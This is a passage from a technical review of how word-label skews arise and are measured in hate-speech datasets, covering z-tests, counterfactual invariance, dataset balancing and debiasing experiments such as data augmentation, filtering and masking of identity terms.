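Some hate-speech annotators have worked under a milder version of this rule. *DefVerify* (2024), which compares hate-speech models with their datasets' definitions, quotes the paper behind a dataset of 25,000 tweets that Thomas Davidson and others released in 2017. The annotators were told that the presence of a particular word, however offensive, did not necessarily make a tweet hate speech. Gardner's condition is stricter, since it requires that no single word even change the odds of a label.

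### How biased sampling creates a skew

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of data collection to explain how skews arise. Suppose half of the texts containing word x are hateful (y = 1) and half are harmless. A collector draws texts one at a time. Whenever a harmless text contains x, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again.

Let f be the share of texts that contain x. A draw is hateful and contains x with probability f/2. With probability fr/2 the collector rejects the draw and starts over, which gives the same chance again:

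P(y = 1, x) = f/2 + (fr/2) · P(y = 1, x), so P(y = 1, x) = f / (2 − fr)

For texts that contain x under either label, the collector also keeps a share 1 − r of the harmless ones:

P(x) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) · P(x), so P(x) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first result by the second removes f:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

Suppose 1,000 texts contain the word, 500 hateful and 500 harmless. With no rejection, 50% of the texts with the word are hateful. If a collector rejects one harmless text in five (r = 0.2), 500 hateful and 400 harmless texts remain, so the hateful share rises to 500/900, or 56%. It is 67% at r = 0.5 and 100% at r = 1.

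Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of what many biases do to the data, such as instructions that prime annotators to use certain words, and not as a description of how people build datasets. For hate speech, though, it is sometimes close to a literal description, because a builder who searches for abuse about a group leaves out most of the harmless posts about it.

More data from the same source doesn't remove the skew, because 1/(2 − r) doesn't depend on the number of texts. A larger sample only reduces the random variation around that value. If the true share is 56% instead of an unskewed 50%, the observed share has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points with 400 texts and 0.25 points with 40,000, but it averages 56% in both cases. A test set from the same source has the same skew, so a classifier that relies on the word will also do well on the test.

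Adding annotators helps when their biases differ, because the differences tend to cancel out. Biases that all annotators share, such as those from the same instructions or the same prejudices in society, remain no matter how many annotators there are.

### The z-test

The same paper gives a test for whether a word's link to a label is stronger than chance would produce:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

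Here p̂ is the observed share of the word's uses that fall under the label, p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated, and n is the number of uses. For example, 56% of a word's uses might be labeled hateful when 50% would be expected.

With 400 uses, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.06/0.025 = 2.4.

With 40 uses, the denominator is √(0.25/40) = 0.079, and z = 0.06/0.079 = 0.76.

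If the word had no link to the label, z would be 2.4 or more about 8 times in 1,000, and 0.76 or more about 22 times in 100. So the 56% is fairly good evidence of a skew when the word has 400 uses, and almost no evidence when it has 40. PMI is 0.16 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how often the word occurs.

An auditor who tests a whole vocabulary will find some high z-scores by chance. Among 28,000 common words with no real link to the label, about 230 would reach a z-score of 2.4. Gardner and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate (1%) by the number of words tested. For 28,000 words, that raises the cut-off to about 5. A word with 400 uses must then have the label in 62% of them to pass, and a word at 56% needs about 1,700 uses. *ToMATO* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about people's mental states, uses a looser cut-off. It marks a word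 as biased when z is beyond ±1.96, and finds that 1.16% to 6.04% of the vocabulary is marked in four benchmarks. Chance alone puts about 5% of sufficiently common words beyond that cut-off, so many of the marked words may have no real link to the answers.

Gardner and colleagues ran their test on SNLI, a dataset in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They found far more skewed words than earlier work based on PMI had suggested. Many were very common words with a slight skew. "For" and "to" had the highest z-scores for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment". To see whether these skews affected a model, they gave a trained model single-word inputs. Its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest z-scores than for the 50 with the lowest. On a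 dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2.2 points for the one label they tested. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the paper acknowledges, so the effect inside a real sentence may differ.

In hate-speech data, the competency test also picks out words that no moderator would worry about. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) applied PMI and the competency test to the same 25,000 tweets that *DefVerify* describes. After setting aside words from a list of hate terms, it found that both methods ranked "is", "the", "trash" and the full stop highly. The z-score measures the evidence for a link, so a very common token can score highly even if its link to a label is tiny. Gardner and colleagues found many fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full set. Random sampling does not change the underlying skews, so much of the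 drop comes from the smaller counts. An auditor who compares datasets of different sizes should look at p̂ as well as z.

### The base rate in place of 50%

The expected share, p₀, is 50% only if half of the texts are hateful. For SNLI, which has three labels in equal numbers, Gardner and colleagues set p₀ at one third. Hate-speech datasets are rarely balanced, so p₀ should be the share of hateful texts in the dataset the counts come from.

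Testing against 50% instead of the base rate can reverse a result. *DefVerify* gives a base rate of 26.2% for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has 39,565 comments. A word with no link to the label would appear in hateful comments at that rate. If it occurred 400 times, a test against 50% would give z = −9.5, and most ordinary words in the corpus would look like strong signs of harmlessness. In the invented dataset behind the four rankings, 20 of the 80 comments with "woman" were hateful and the base rate was 10%. Against 50%, z for "woman" is −4.5, which would suggest that the word is a sign of harmlessness. Against 10%, z is +4.5, so the word is well over-represented in hateful comments.

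This changes Gardner's definition slightly. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that the argument still holds if the label must be independent of the word rather than evenly split given the word. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, likewise call a word biased when the label distribution of texts containing it differs greatly from that of the whole dataset.

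The rejection formula has an unbalanced version too. If the base rate is b, a collector keeps all the hateful texts with the word and a share 1 − r of the harmless ones, so

P(y = 1 | x) = b / (1 − r(1 − b))

In the dataset where 14% of all posts were abusive but almost 80% of those mentioning "Jew" were, r would have to be about 0.96 if the word had no link to abuse at the source. The builders' method would then have discarded 24 of every 25 harmless posts that contained the word. If people on that site used the word mostly in abuse, a lower r would be enough. Neither the formula nor the z-test can distinguish these explanations.

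### A word that correlates and a word that matters

Eisenstein objects to looking only for correlation. He works with short restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was amazing", which have a topic, a linking verb and an adjective. By construction, only the verb and the adjective affect whether the review is positive.

Suppose reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi, and three quarters of the pizza reviews are positive. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but changing only that word to "sushi" in a given review doesn't change the label. Eisenstein calls such a label counterfactually invariant to the word. The football words in the Waseem and Hovy tweets are similar, since replacing "commentator" with "pilot" in a sexist tweet would usually leave it sexist.

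A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that half of the reviews use a negated verb such as "isn't", and that negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews. "Delicious" then occurs as often in negative reviews ("isn't delicious") as in positive ones, so it has no correlation with the label. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the meaning of any review it is in. In a hate-speech dataset, "refugees are vermin" and "refugees are not vermin" might occur equally often, the first from attackers and the second from people answering them. If half of the dataset is hateful, "vermin" has a z-score of zero, but replacing it with "neighbours" would still turn the first sentence from hateful to harmless.

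Gardner and colleagues attribute correlations between words and labels to bias and priming in the people who produce the data. Eisenstein shows that they also appear without such bias. In his example, words have no link to the label only when positive and negative reviews cover each topic equally and use negation exactly half the time, and a larger grammar adds more conditions. Almost every real dataset will therefore have some words that correlate with the label. He suggests that work on datasets should focus on those where changing the word would not change the label. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task, which word counts don't provide.

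He also argues that these words are a particular worry because whether reviewers like pizza can easily differ from one site to the next, while the meaning of "delicious" rarely does. A classifier that relies on the topic is therefore more likely to fail on new data. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an exception, the tide and the amount of light at night. Changing the tide would not change the light, since both depend on the moon, but the correlation is stable and can be useful. Similarly, a group's name could be a stable predictor of hate on a site where people mostly use it in abuse. A moderator who relied on it might gain accuracy overall, but would also remove the harmless posts that mention the group, many of them probably by its own members.

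### Necessary and sufficient words

Eisenstein's distinction is still awkward to apply to identity terms, because changing one often changes the label. Most definitions of hate speech require a target group. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), an evaluation of models for hate-speech moderation, includes a definition under which abuse that doesn't target a protected group is not hate. Its definition for another dataset limits the target to vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups. Under that second definition, replacing the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one can correctly change the label.

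Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties that are useful here. Both concern what would happen to a text's true label after an edit:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the word and the label would lose the label if another word replaced it.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither the word nor the label would gain the label if someone put the word in.

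A director's name in a film review has a low probability of being either necessary or sufficient for the label, since it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. Joshi and colleagues say that a model should ignore such words. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so even a perfect reader has to use it, but a model should not treat it as enough to decide the label. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and admit that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word. The probabilities are also hard to measure, because someone has to judge the label of each edited text.

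Joshi and colleagues studied sentence pairs and synthetic sequences, but their distinction between necessary and sufficient features fits hate speech well. "I hate women" is hateful and "I hate oranges" is not, so the group's name is necessary to make the first sentence hateful. "I live with two women" is harmless, so the name is not sufficient. The definition of hate speech requires a target, but a writer can supply one with a slur, a pronoun or a hint. A group's name is therefore necessary in some hateful texts and absent from others.

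Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measured the equivalent properties of trained classifiers, using the classifier's prediction in place of the true label. They took openly hateful sentences about women and Muslims from HateCheck, a set of handwritten tests for hate-speech classifiers. To estimate necessity, they replaced the identity term, sometimes together with other words, and recorded how often the prediction changed. To estimate sufficiency, they kept the term, replaced other words, and recorded how often the classifier still labelled the text hateful. The replacements came from a language model trained only on harmless comments, so that the new words would not add hate. The table gives results for three BERT classifiers trained on hate labels. The "wrongly flagged" columns cover neutral and positive sentences about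 the group.

| Training data | Necessity, "women" | Sufficiency, "women" | Wrongly flagged, women | Necessity, "Muslims" | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Wrongly flagged, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2018 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Twitter, 2017 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Reddit, 2021 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |

The definition calls for high necessity, and the Reddit classifier, which had the highest necessity values, wrongly flagged almost no abuse aimed at individuals, objects or groups such as artists. The problem is sufficiency, because the word "Muslims" was nearly enough on its own for these classifiers to flag a sentence. They flagged about four in five harmless sentences about Muslims.

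Low necessity causes a different error, in which the classifier flags hostility towards objects. A classifier trained on the "abuse" labels of the 2018 Twitter data had a necessity of 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims", and it flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." An audit that treats any reliance on identity terms as a fault would push a classifier towards this error.

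Teaching a model that a post must name a group to be hateful can make it treat any post that names one as hateful. Some builders add copies of their training texts, edited just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing a gendered word. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, found that such copies usually improved the overall F1 score but made models flag more harmless posts. For a BERT model that detects sexism, the false positive rate on tweets with gendered words rose from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, the rate rose from 36% to 43% on tweets with identity terms but fell from 24% to 8% on HateCheck. Sen and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the edits in the hate-speech data, most of which changed emotional words.

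These models are small by current standards and the figures apply only to them, but the consequence for word counts is general. A word that is necessary but not sufficient will normally be over-represented among hateful texts, even with perfect sampling and annotation. A skew for "Muslim" is therefore partly legitimate, and the z-test does not measure how much of it is.

### Balancing words leaves their combinations

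Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that a builder can't fix the problem of skewed words by adding, removing or reweighting texts until every word is equally common under each label. Their example is a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once under each label, so the set meets Gardner's condition exactly. A model can still get every example right by memorising the pairs. It would then probably call "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and it would have to guess at "good" alone.

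Gardner's argument about single words also applies to pairs, since context can reverse the meaning of "very good". The next step would be to balance pairs, then groups of three. But in the four-phrase set, only the pairs give information about the labels, so balancing them would leave nothing to learn. In general, balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would remove all of the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove the spurious cues and keep the useful ones.

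They also question whether balancing is desirable, because readers rely on default assumptions when a text doesn't give the full context. For example, readers assume that people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that had unlearned this would interpret text less accurately. They make an exception for social biases, because default assumptions about a group do harm. Balancing is a reasonable aim in those cases, although it works no better than elsewhere.

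Serrano and colleagues weighted the training examples in real datasets so that the labels would be as even as possible for every word that occurs at least 100 times. In SNLI this covered 3,866 words and reduced the average gap between the label shares and an even split from 0.057 to 0.040. In a dataset of duplicate questions the gap fell from 0.154 to 0.047. But for 200 random two-word phrases in each dataset, the average gap grew from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI and from 0.215 to 0.224 in the question data. Models trained on the reweighted versions of these two datasets still did better on examples that fitted the original word skews, though the evidence for this was weaker than before reweighting.

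Neither task is hate detection. Serrano and colleagues chose them because a single word shouldn't predict the label in either one. That assumption is safer for duplicate questions than for insults. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the task. A weight applies to a whole text, so a change that balances one word across the labels also changes the balance of every phrase in the texts that receive more weight.

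### Two corpora with the same keyword table

A keyword table has the same limitation as word-by-word balancing. An invented example has two corpora, each with 100 hateful and 100 non-hateful comments, and considers one identity term and one hostile word, such as "disgusting".

| Comment contains | A: hateful | A: other | B: hateful | B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
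| Identity term alone | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Hostile word alone | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Neither word | 40 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

In corpus A, the identity term is in 60 hateful comments, all of which also contain the hostile word, and in 20 others. In corpus B it is in 20 + 40 = 60 hateful comments and again in 20 others. The hostile word has the same totals. The keyword tables are therefore identical:

| Word | Hateful comments | Other comments |
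|---|---|---|
| Identity term | 60 | 20 |
| Hostile word | 60 | 20 |

Every statistic computed from these counts is also identical. In both corpora, 75% of the comments with the identity term are hateful, compared with a base rate of 50%, which gives a PMI of 0.58 and a z-score of 4.5.

A comment with the identity term but not the hostile word is never hateful in corpus A and always hateful in corpus B. Corpus A could come from a forum where people talk normally about the group, complain that the food is disgusting, and are hateful when they combine the two. Another 40 hateful comments in A use neither word. In corpus B, people often attack the group without the hostile word, and half of the comments with both words are harmless, perhaps because they quote an attack to condemn it. A classifier that learned the pattern in A would be right to pass "I live with two women". One that learned the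 pattern in B would flag it, and an auditor with only the keyword table couldn't tell which to expect.

### What a naive Bayes classifier learns

For one kind of classifier the table would be enough. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each word is under each label, then combines the words as if they occurred independently of one another within a label. In the version that uses only the presence or absence of each word,

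P(hate | text) = P(hate) · Π P(wᵢ | hate) / [ P(hate) · Π P(wᵢ | hate) + P(other) · Π P(wᵢ | other) ]

where Π means "multiply over all words in the vocabulary" and wᵢ records whether word i is present or absent. Everything in the formula comes from the number of comments under each label and the number that contain each word. A full table of word presence by label, with the label totals, therefore contains all that this classifier learns. A published list of the top ten words is only a part of that table.

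In both corpora, the identity term occurs in 60% of the hateful comments and 20% of the others, and so does the hostile word. For a comment with the identity term alone, the score is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

The 0.4 and 0.8 are the shares of comments without the hostile word. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Comment contains | Hateful in A | Hateful in B | Naive Bayes score in both |
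|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 100% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Identity term alone | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Hostile word alone | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Neither word | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier gets 90% of corpus B right but only 60% of corpus A. It misclassifies all 20 harmless comments in A that mention the group without the hostile word. This is identity-term bias, and in this case an auditor could have predicted it from the table.

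A model that reads the words in combination can learn the four rows separately. It would reach 80% on corpus A and would not flag any comment with the identity term alone. On corpus B it would stay at 90%, because half of the comments with both words are hateful and nothing else distinguishes those from the other half. The keyword table does not show that such a model would treat the identity term in opposite ways after training on the two corpora.

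The table doesn't fully determine even the simple weighted sum that Davidson and colleagues used, which has one weight per word. Words that occur in the same comments affect each other's weights because training fits all the weights together. With these two words as its only inputs, the model scores a comment with the identity term alone at 0.57 after training on corpus A and 0.60 after training on corpus B.

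A table of word pairs would distinguish the two corpora, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, most of them too rare to test. Pairing 30 identity terms with 500 insults gives only 15,000 pairs, but it misses hostility that uses none of the listed insults. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) instead used a language model to propose patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text fits the pattern. They kept the patterns with a statistically reliable link to a label, then edited each one out of texts to see whether a trained model's prediction changed.

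On CivilComments, a large collection of online comments with toxicity labels, the ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none named a group. Six of the ten patterns from the new method contained identity terms. Both of the older language models that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on all ten patterns when the edits could remove several at once. A table of the top ten keywords would have suggested that identity terms were not a problem in this dataset.

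The opposite mistake is also possible. In a task like SNLI's, the researchers found a pattern pairing "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the pattern was present, but removing it had no reliable effect on either model's predictions.

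## Experiments that change the training data or the model

The most direct way to test whether a skew in the data causes a classifier's errors is to change the data, train the classifier again and check whether the errors change too. Some researchers have added harmless texts, deleted texts, corrected labels or hidden particular words. Others have kept the data fixed and changed the model.

### Balancing the word "gay" in Wikipedia comments

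An early experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic. The first classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". To find out why, the researchers counted how often each of 51 identity terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments, and these counts helped to explain the high scores.

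Those two percentages, together with the base rate, give the chance that a comment is toxic if it contains the term:

P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) · P(toxic) / P(term)

In the test set, 9.6% of the comments, which came from the same collection, were toxic. For "gay" the result is 3% × 9.6% / 0.5%, or 58%. The table lists ten of the terms in order of their frequency in toxic comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
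|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Ranking these terms by raw frequency in toxic comments would put "white" second and "queer" fifth, although a comment with "queer" is about four times as likely to be toxic as one with "white". The figures for the rarest terms are rough. The 19% for "transgender", for example, is based on about five toxic comments (0.04% of about 12,300).

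The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which detects sequences of a few words and can in principle distinguish an insult from a neutral use. But, like Perspective's, its training data had too few neutral uses of "gay" for it to learn the difference. Dixon and colleagues therefore added harmless texts containing the most skewed terms until the share of toxic texts among those containing each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. The added texts came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 confirmed this for 99.5% of them.

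They added 4,620 texts in all. Since "gay" is six times as common in toxic comments as overall, the number of comments containing it had to grow about sixfold, from roughly 640 to 3,800. That word probably accounts for more than two thirds of the additions.

They then trained the same network on three datasets: the original comments, the comments plus the 4,620 chosen texts, and the comments plus 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles. The random texts were a control to check whether any extra data would have helped. Training involves chance, so they trained each version ten times.

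One test set held 31,866 ordinary comments. The other held 77,000 sentences made from templates, half of them toxic, with each identity term inserted in turn. "I am a … person, ask me anything" is a harmless template, and "I hate all …" is a toxic one. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, and the sum of the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate:

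Σ | FPR − FPR(t) |

Here FPR is the false positive rate on all template sentences, and FPR(t) is the rate on those with term t. The sum for false negatives is defined the same way.

| Measure | Original data | Random texts added | Balancing texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
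| False negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51 for a single model, so the published figures probably add up all ten runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of 14.5 percentage points with the original data, 15.2 with the random texts and 10.4 with the balancing texts. Pinned AUC, another measure the researchers introduced, was also better with the balancing texts.

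This is good evidence that the skew caused part of the bias, because adding the same amount of randomly chosen text did not help. But about 70% of the variation between terms remained after balancing. Either the skew was only part of the cause, or sentences from an encyclopedia were too unlike comments to correct it fully. Adding only harmless texts could also teach a model to treat group names as a sign of harmlessness. The false negative rates did not become more uneven, which is reassuring but does not rule out high rates.

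The count also missed "bisexual", because the word is less common in toxic comments than in comments overall. Yet it comes second, after "queer", in the researchers' chart of false positive rates, which appears to run from the worst term to the best. Only about 38 training comments contained the word. Neural networks often treat words that appear in similar contexts alike, so the association with toxicity may have spread to "bisexual" from more common words such as "gay".

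### One dataset and several learned rules

The opposite experiment keeps the data the same and changes the model. Moon, Cho and Lee (2020), in *BEEP! Korean Corpus of Online News Comments for Toxic Speech Detection*, labelled about 9,400 of the most downvoted comments on Korean entertainment news. Three annotators decided whether each comment contained gender bias, another bias or none. About 16% of the comments were labelled as gender-biased, and this label correlated strongly with common words such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman".

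Moon and colleagues trained a convolutional network that looks for short strings of characters, a BiLSTM that processes the text in sequence in both directions, and a Korean version of BERT on these comments. The models' F1 scores on the gender label were 0.519, 0.055 and 0.693, respectively.

The networks trained on this dataset learned different rules, although a keyword table for the dataset would be the same for all of them. The character network labelled "I think she is the prettiest among all the celebs" as biased and missed the bias in "What a long life for a GAY". Moon and colleagues attribute this to particular words, since such networks are good at picking up vocabulary. The BiLSTM, by contrast, seems to have assigned the gender label very rarely, so "she" is unlikely to have caused many false positives. Its F1 on comments without bias was 0.819, and a program that always answered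 "none" would score about 0.79 on data with this mix of labels.

BERT's advantage may not come from its design, because it had already learned from a large amount of Korean text. The test set has just 974 comments, of which about 150 would have the gender label. The two quoted sentences are only examples, and the researchers did not measure how often each network misjudged harmless comments containing "she".

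The choice of network mattered much less in a far larger dataset. Kumar and Kumar (2021), in *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, trained 24 versions of two kinds of network on more than 1.8 million comments labeled for toxicity, varying the network's size and its initial word representations. A combined score for accuracy and evenness across groups, on which 1 is perfect, ranged only from 0.919 to 0.935.

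For each of nine groups, they also report what share of the comments mentioning the group are toxic, and how well the largest networks ranked the toxic ones above the harmless ones.

| Group mentioned | Toxic share of comments | Average AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 0.858 |
| Homosexual | 19.0% | 0.862 |
| White | 17.8% | 0.885 |
| Muslim | 14.9% | 0.904 |
| Mental illness | 14.1% | 0.920 |
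| Jewish | 10.3% | 0.932 |
| Male | 9.6% | 0.941 |
| Female | 9.1% | 0.946 |
| Christian | 5.6% | 0.961 |

The two columns rank the groups in exactly the same order, so counting the labels before training could have predicted which groups the classifiers would handle worst. This is the strongest evidence for counting in any of these studies, but it is a correlation. Kumar and Kumar did not change the toxic shares and retrain, and groups that attract more abuse may also attract more borderline comments that are hard for any model to judge. Annotators also decided which groups each comment mentions, and a keyword search would only approximate their judgements.

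### Filtering and relabelling tweets

Deleting texts can also weaken the link between a word and a label. Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested this in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them toxic. The presence of a harmless identity term had a correlation of 0.04 with the toxic label, compared with 0.67 for swear words. A classifier trained on all the data still flagged 10.2% of the harmless tweets that contained an identity term and 64.7% of those that contained a swear word.

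One of their filters, DataMaps, trains a model once and records how confident it is in the correct label of each text at successive stages of training. A text is easy if the model is confident throughout, hard if it is never confident, and ambiguous if its confidence fluctuates. Zhou and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of text, using a third of the data each time. The table compares the results for identity terms.

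| Training tweets | Correlation of identity terms with the toxic label | False positive rate, tweets with identity terms | F1, tweets with identity terms | F1, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.045 | 10.2% | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Random third | 0.035 | 9.3% | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Ambiguous third | 0.013 | 7.4% | 89.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard third | 0.008 | 6.3% | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Easy third | 0.077 | 5.9% | 86.8 | 91.9 |

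The correlation was more than nine times as high in the easy third as in the hard third, but the two classifiers had about the same false positive rate. The rates were 5.9% and 6.3%, and they differed by less than the variation between training runs. An auditor who ranked the five training sets by skew would have expected the easy third to produce the most biased classifier.

Part of the explanation is that the classifier trained on easy tweets must have missed more of the toxic tweets with identity terms, since its F1 on tweets with those terms fell even though it had fewer false positives. Zhou and colleagues also found many wrong labels in the test set. In the examples they give, the classifier trained on easy tweets predicted the same wrong labels, which would make its measured error rates lower than its true ones.

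Other methods gave mixed results. A different filter, AFLite, removes the texts that simple classifiers get right, which are thought to contain superficial cues. After this filtering, the false positive rate for identity terms was 11.3%. Zhou and colleagues also tried debiased training, in which they train the main model alongside a small one that receives only the listed words, then discard the small one. Because the small model already accounts for those words, the main model gains little by relying on them. Applied to swear words, this method reduced the false positive rate for tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. But it also lowered the overall F1 from 92.3 to 85.6 and raised the false positive rate for identity terms from 10.2% to 14.0%, perhaps because a model that can no longer use one cue relies more on another.

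The researchers also tried correcting labels, but only for dialect. They had GPT-3 rewrite toxic tweets in African American English as white-aligned English, and changed the label to harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. In a separate collection of tweets whose authors had stated their race, the classifier retrained on the new labels flagged 10.6% of tweets by African American authors, down from 12.6%, and 6.9% of tweets by white authors, down from 7.2%. The classifier trained on the hard third left the gap between the two groups almost unchanged.

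The overall F1 fell slightly, to 91.6, but the test labels contain the same annotator bias, so some of the drop may come from the model correctly disagreeing with biased labels. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% of them. They call the method a proof of concept and warn against using it in practice. It also can't be applied to identity terms, because rewriting a sentence in another dialect is supposed to preserve its meaning, but replacing a group's name changes it.

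### Hiding words on four platforms

In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) asked which words a classifier should ignore. They chose English datasets from Reddit, Twitter, Stormfront and Gab that had been collected without keyword searches. For each platform, they ranked words and word fragments by PMI with the hateful label, then combined the four rankings. "White", "black", "jews" and "women" were all in the combined top ten, so identity terms can rank high even in data collected without a keyword search.

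Two annotators labeled each of the top 200 entries as authentic (plausibly signaling hate) or spurious, and as about a minority group or not. Slurs are authentic and about a group, "kill" and "dumb" are authentic but not about a group, "muslim" and "gay" are spurious and about a group, and "people" and "country" are spurious and not about a group. The annotators' agreement was substantial at first (a kappa of 0.69) and rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences, though they could not settle every case.

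Ramponi and Tonelli then trained BERT on each platform's data and tested it on all four. They compared an ordinary version, a version trained only on the most ambiguous third of the texts, and two versions with spurious words in the training data hidden by removal or masking. Removal deletes the word, so "I hate Muslims" becomes "I hate" but keeps its hateful label, and the model may associate the remaining words with hate instead. Masking replaces every listed word with the same placeholder. The placeholder never occurs in real posts, so whatever the model learns about it should not affect its later predictions.

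The table averages their results over the four tests on the training platform and the twelve on another platform. The false positive rate covers only texts that contain spurious identity words.

| Training method | F1, same platform | False positive rate, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positive rate, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.6 | 17.4% | 64.0 | 23.6% |
| Ambiguous third only | 71.5 | 18.5% | 62.9 | 26.0% |
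| Remove identity words | 72.0 | 13.3% | 62.6 | 17.2% |
| Mask identity words | 72.3 | 9.1% | 62.0 | 11.8% |
| Remove other spurious words | 72.7 | 18.0% | 63.9 | 25.6% |
| Mask other spurious words | 72.8 | 16.5% | 63.9 | 23.2% |

Masking identity words halved the false positive rate on other platforms and lowered F1 by two points, though the effect on F1 varied a lot. A model trained on Reddit and tested on Stormfront lost six points, while one trained on Gab and tested on Reddit gained one. Some loss is expected, since a text is often hateful only if it names a group. Masking words such as "people" and "country" made little difference to either measure, although these words might be expected to hurt a classifier on a new platform. Training on ambiguous texts helped with identity terms in the tweets that Zhou and colleagues studied, but here it made the average false positive rate worse.

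Among harmless texts containing identity words, the ordinary model trained on Twitter wrongly flagged 11.0% on Twitter and 41.7% on Gab. The training data was the same in both tests, so any keyword table made from it would be too. Ramponi and Tonelli still see value in the tables as documentation, and propose that builders publish at least the ten words most associated with a label, along with the label's definition and the counting method.

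Their masking depends on the 200 manual decisions. *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection* (Schäfer, Heid and Klinger, 2024) automated the masking on CivilComments by hiding every word above a cut-off for association with a group. This hid 751 words, including "world" and "europe", and F1 on the toxic comments fell from 0.64 to 0.55. The paper's own method leaves the text unchanged. While the model learns to detect toxicity, a second part of the network learns to predict which group a comment mentions from the model's internal representation, and training adjusts the representation to make that prediction harder. F1 stayed at 0.63 to 0.64, and the paper found that the method improved results on groups that were missing from the training data.

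Counterexamples like those Dixon and colleagues added can also be generated automatically. *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2023) used GPT-3 to generate non-hateful sentences containing words such as "Jews", and kept those that passed a majority vote of several models. Averaged over nine hate-speech datasets, F1 was 86.4 with the new sentences, 85.3 with the words removed, 84.6 with them masked and 84.0 with no change. Removing or masking the words didn't lower average F1, but F1 doesn't measure whether errors became more even across groups.

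### What pretraining contributes

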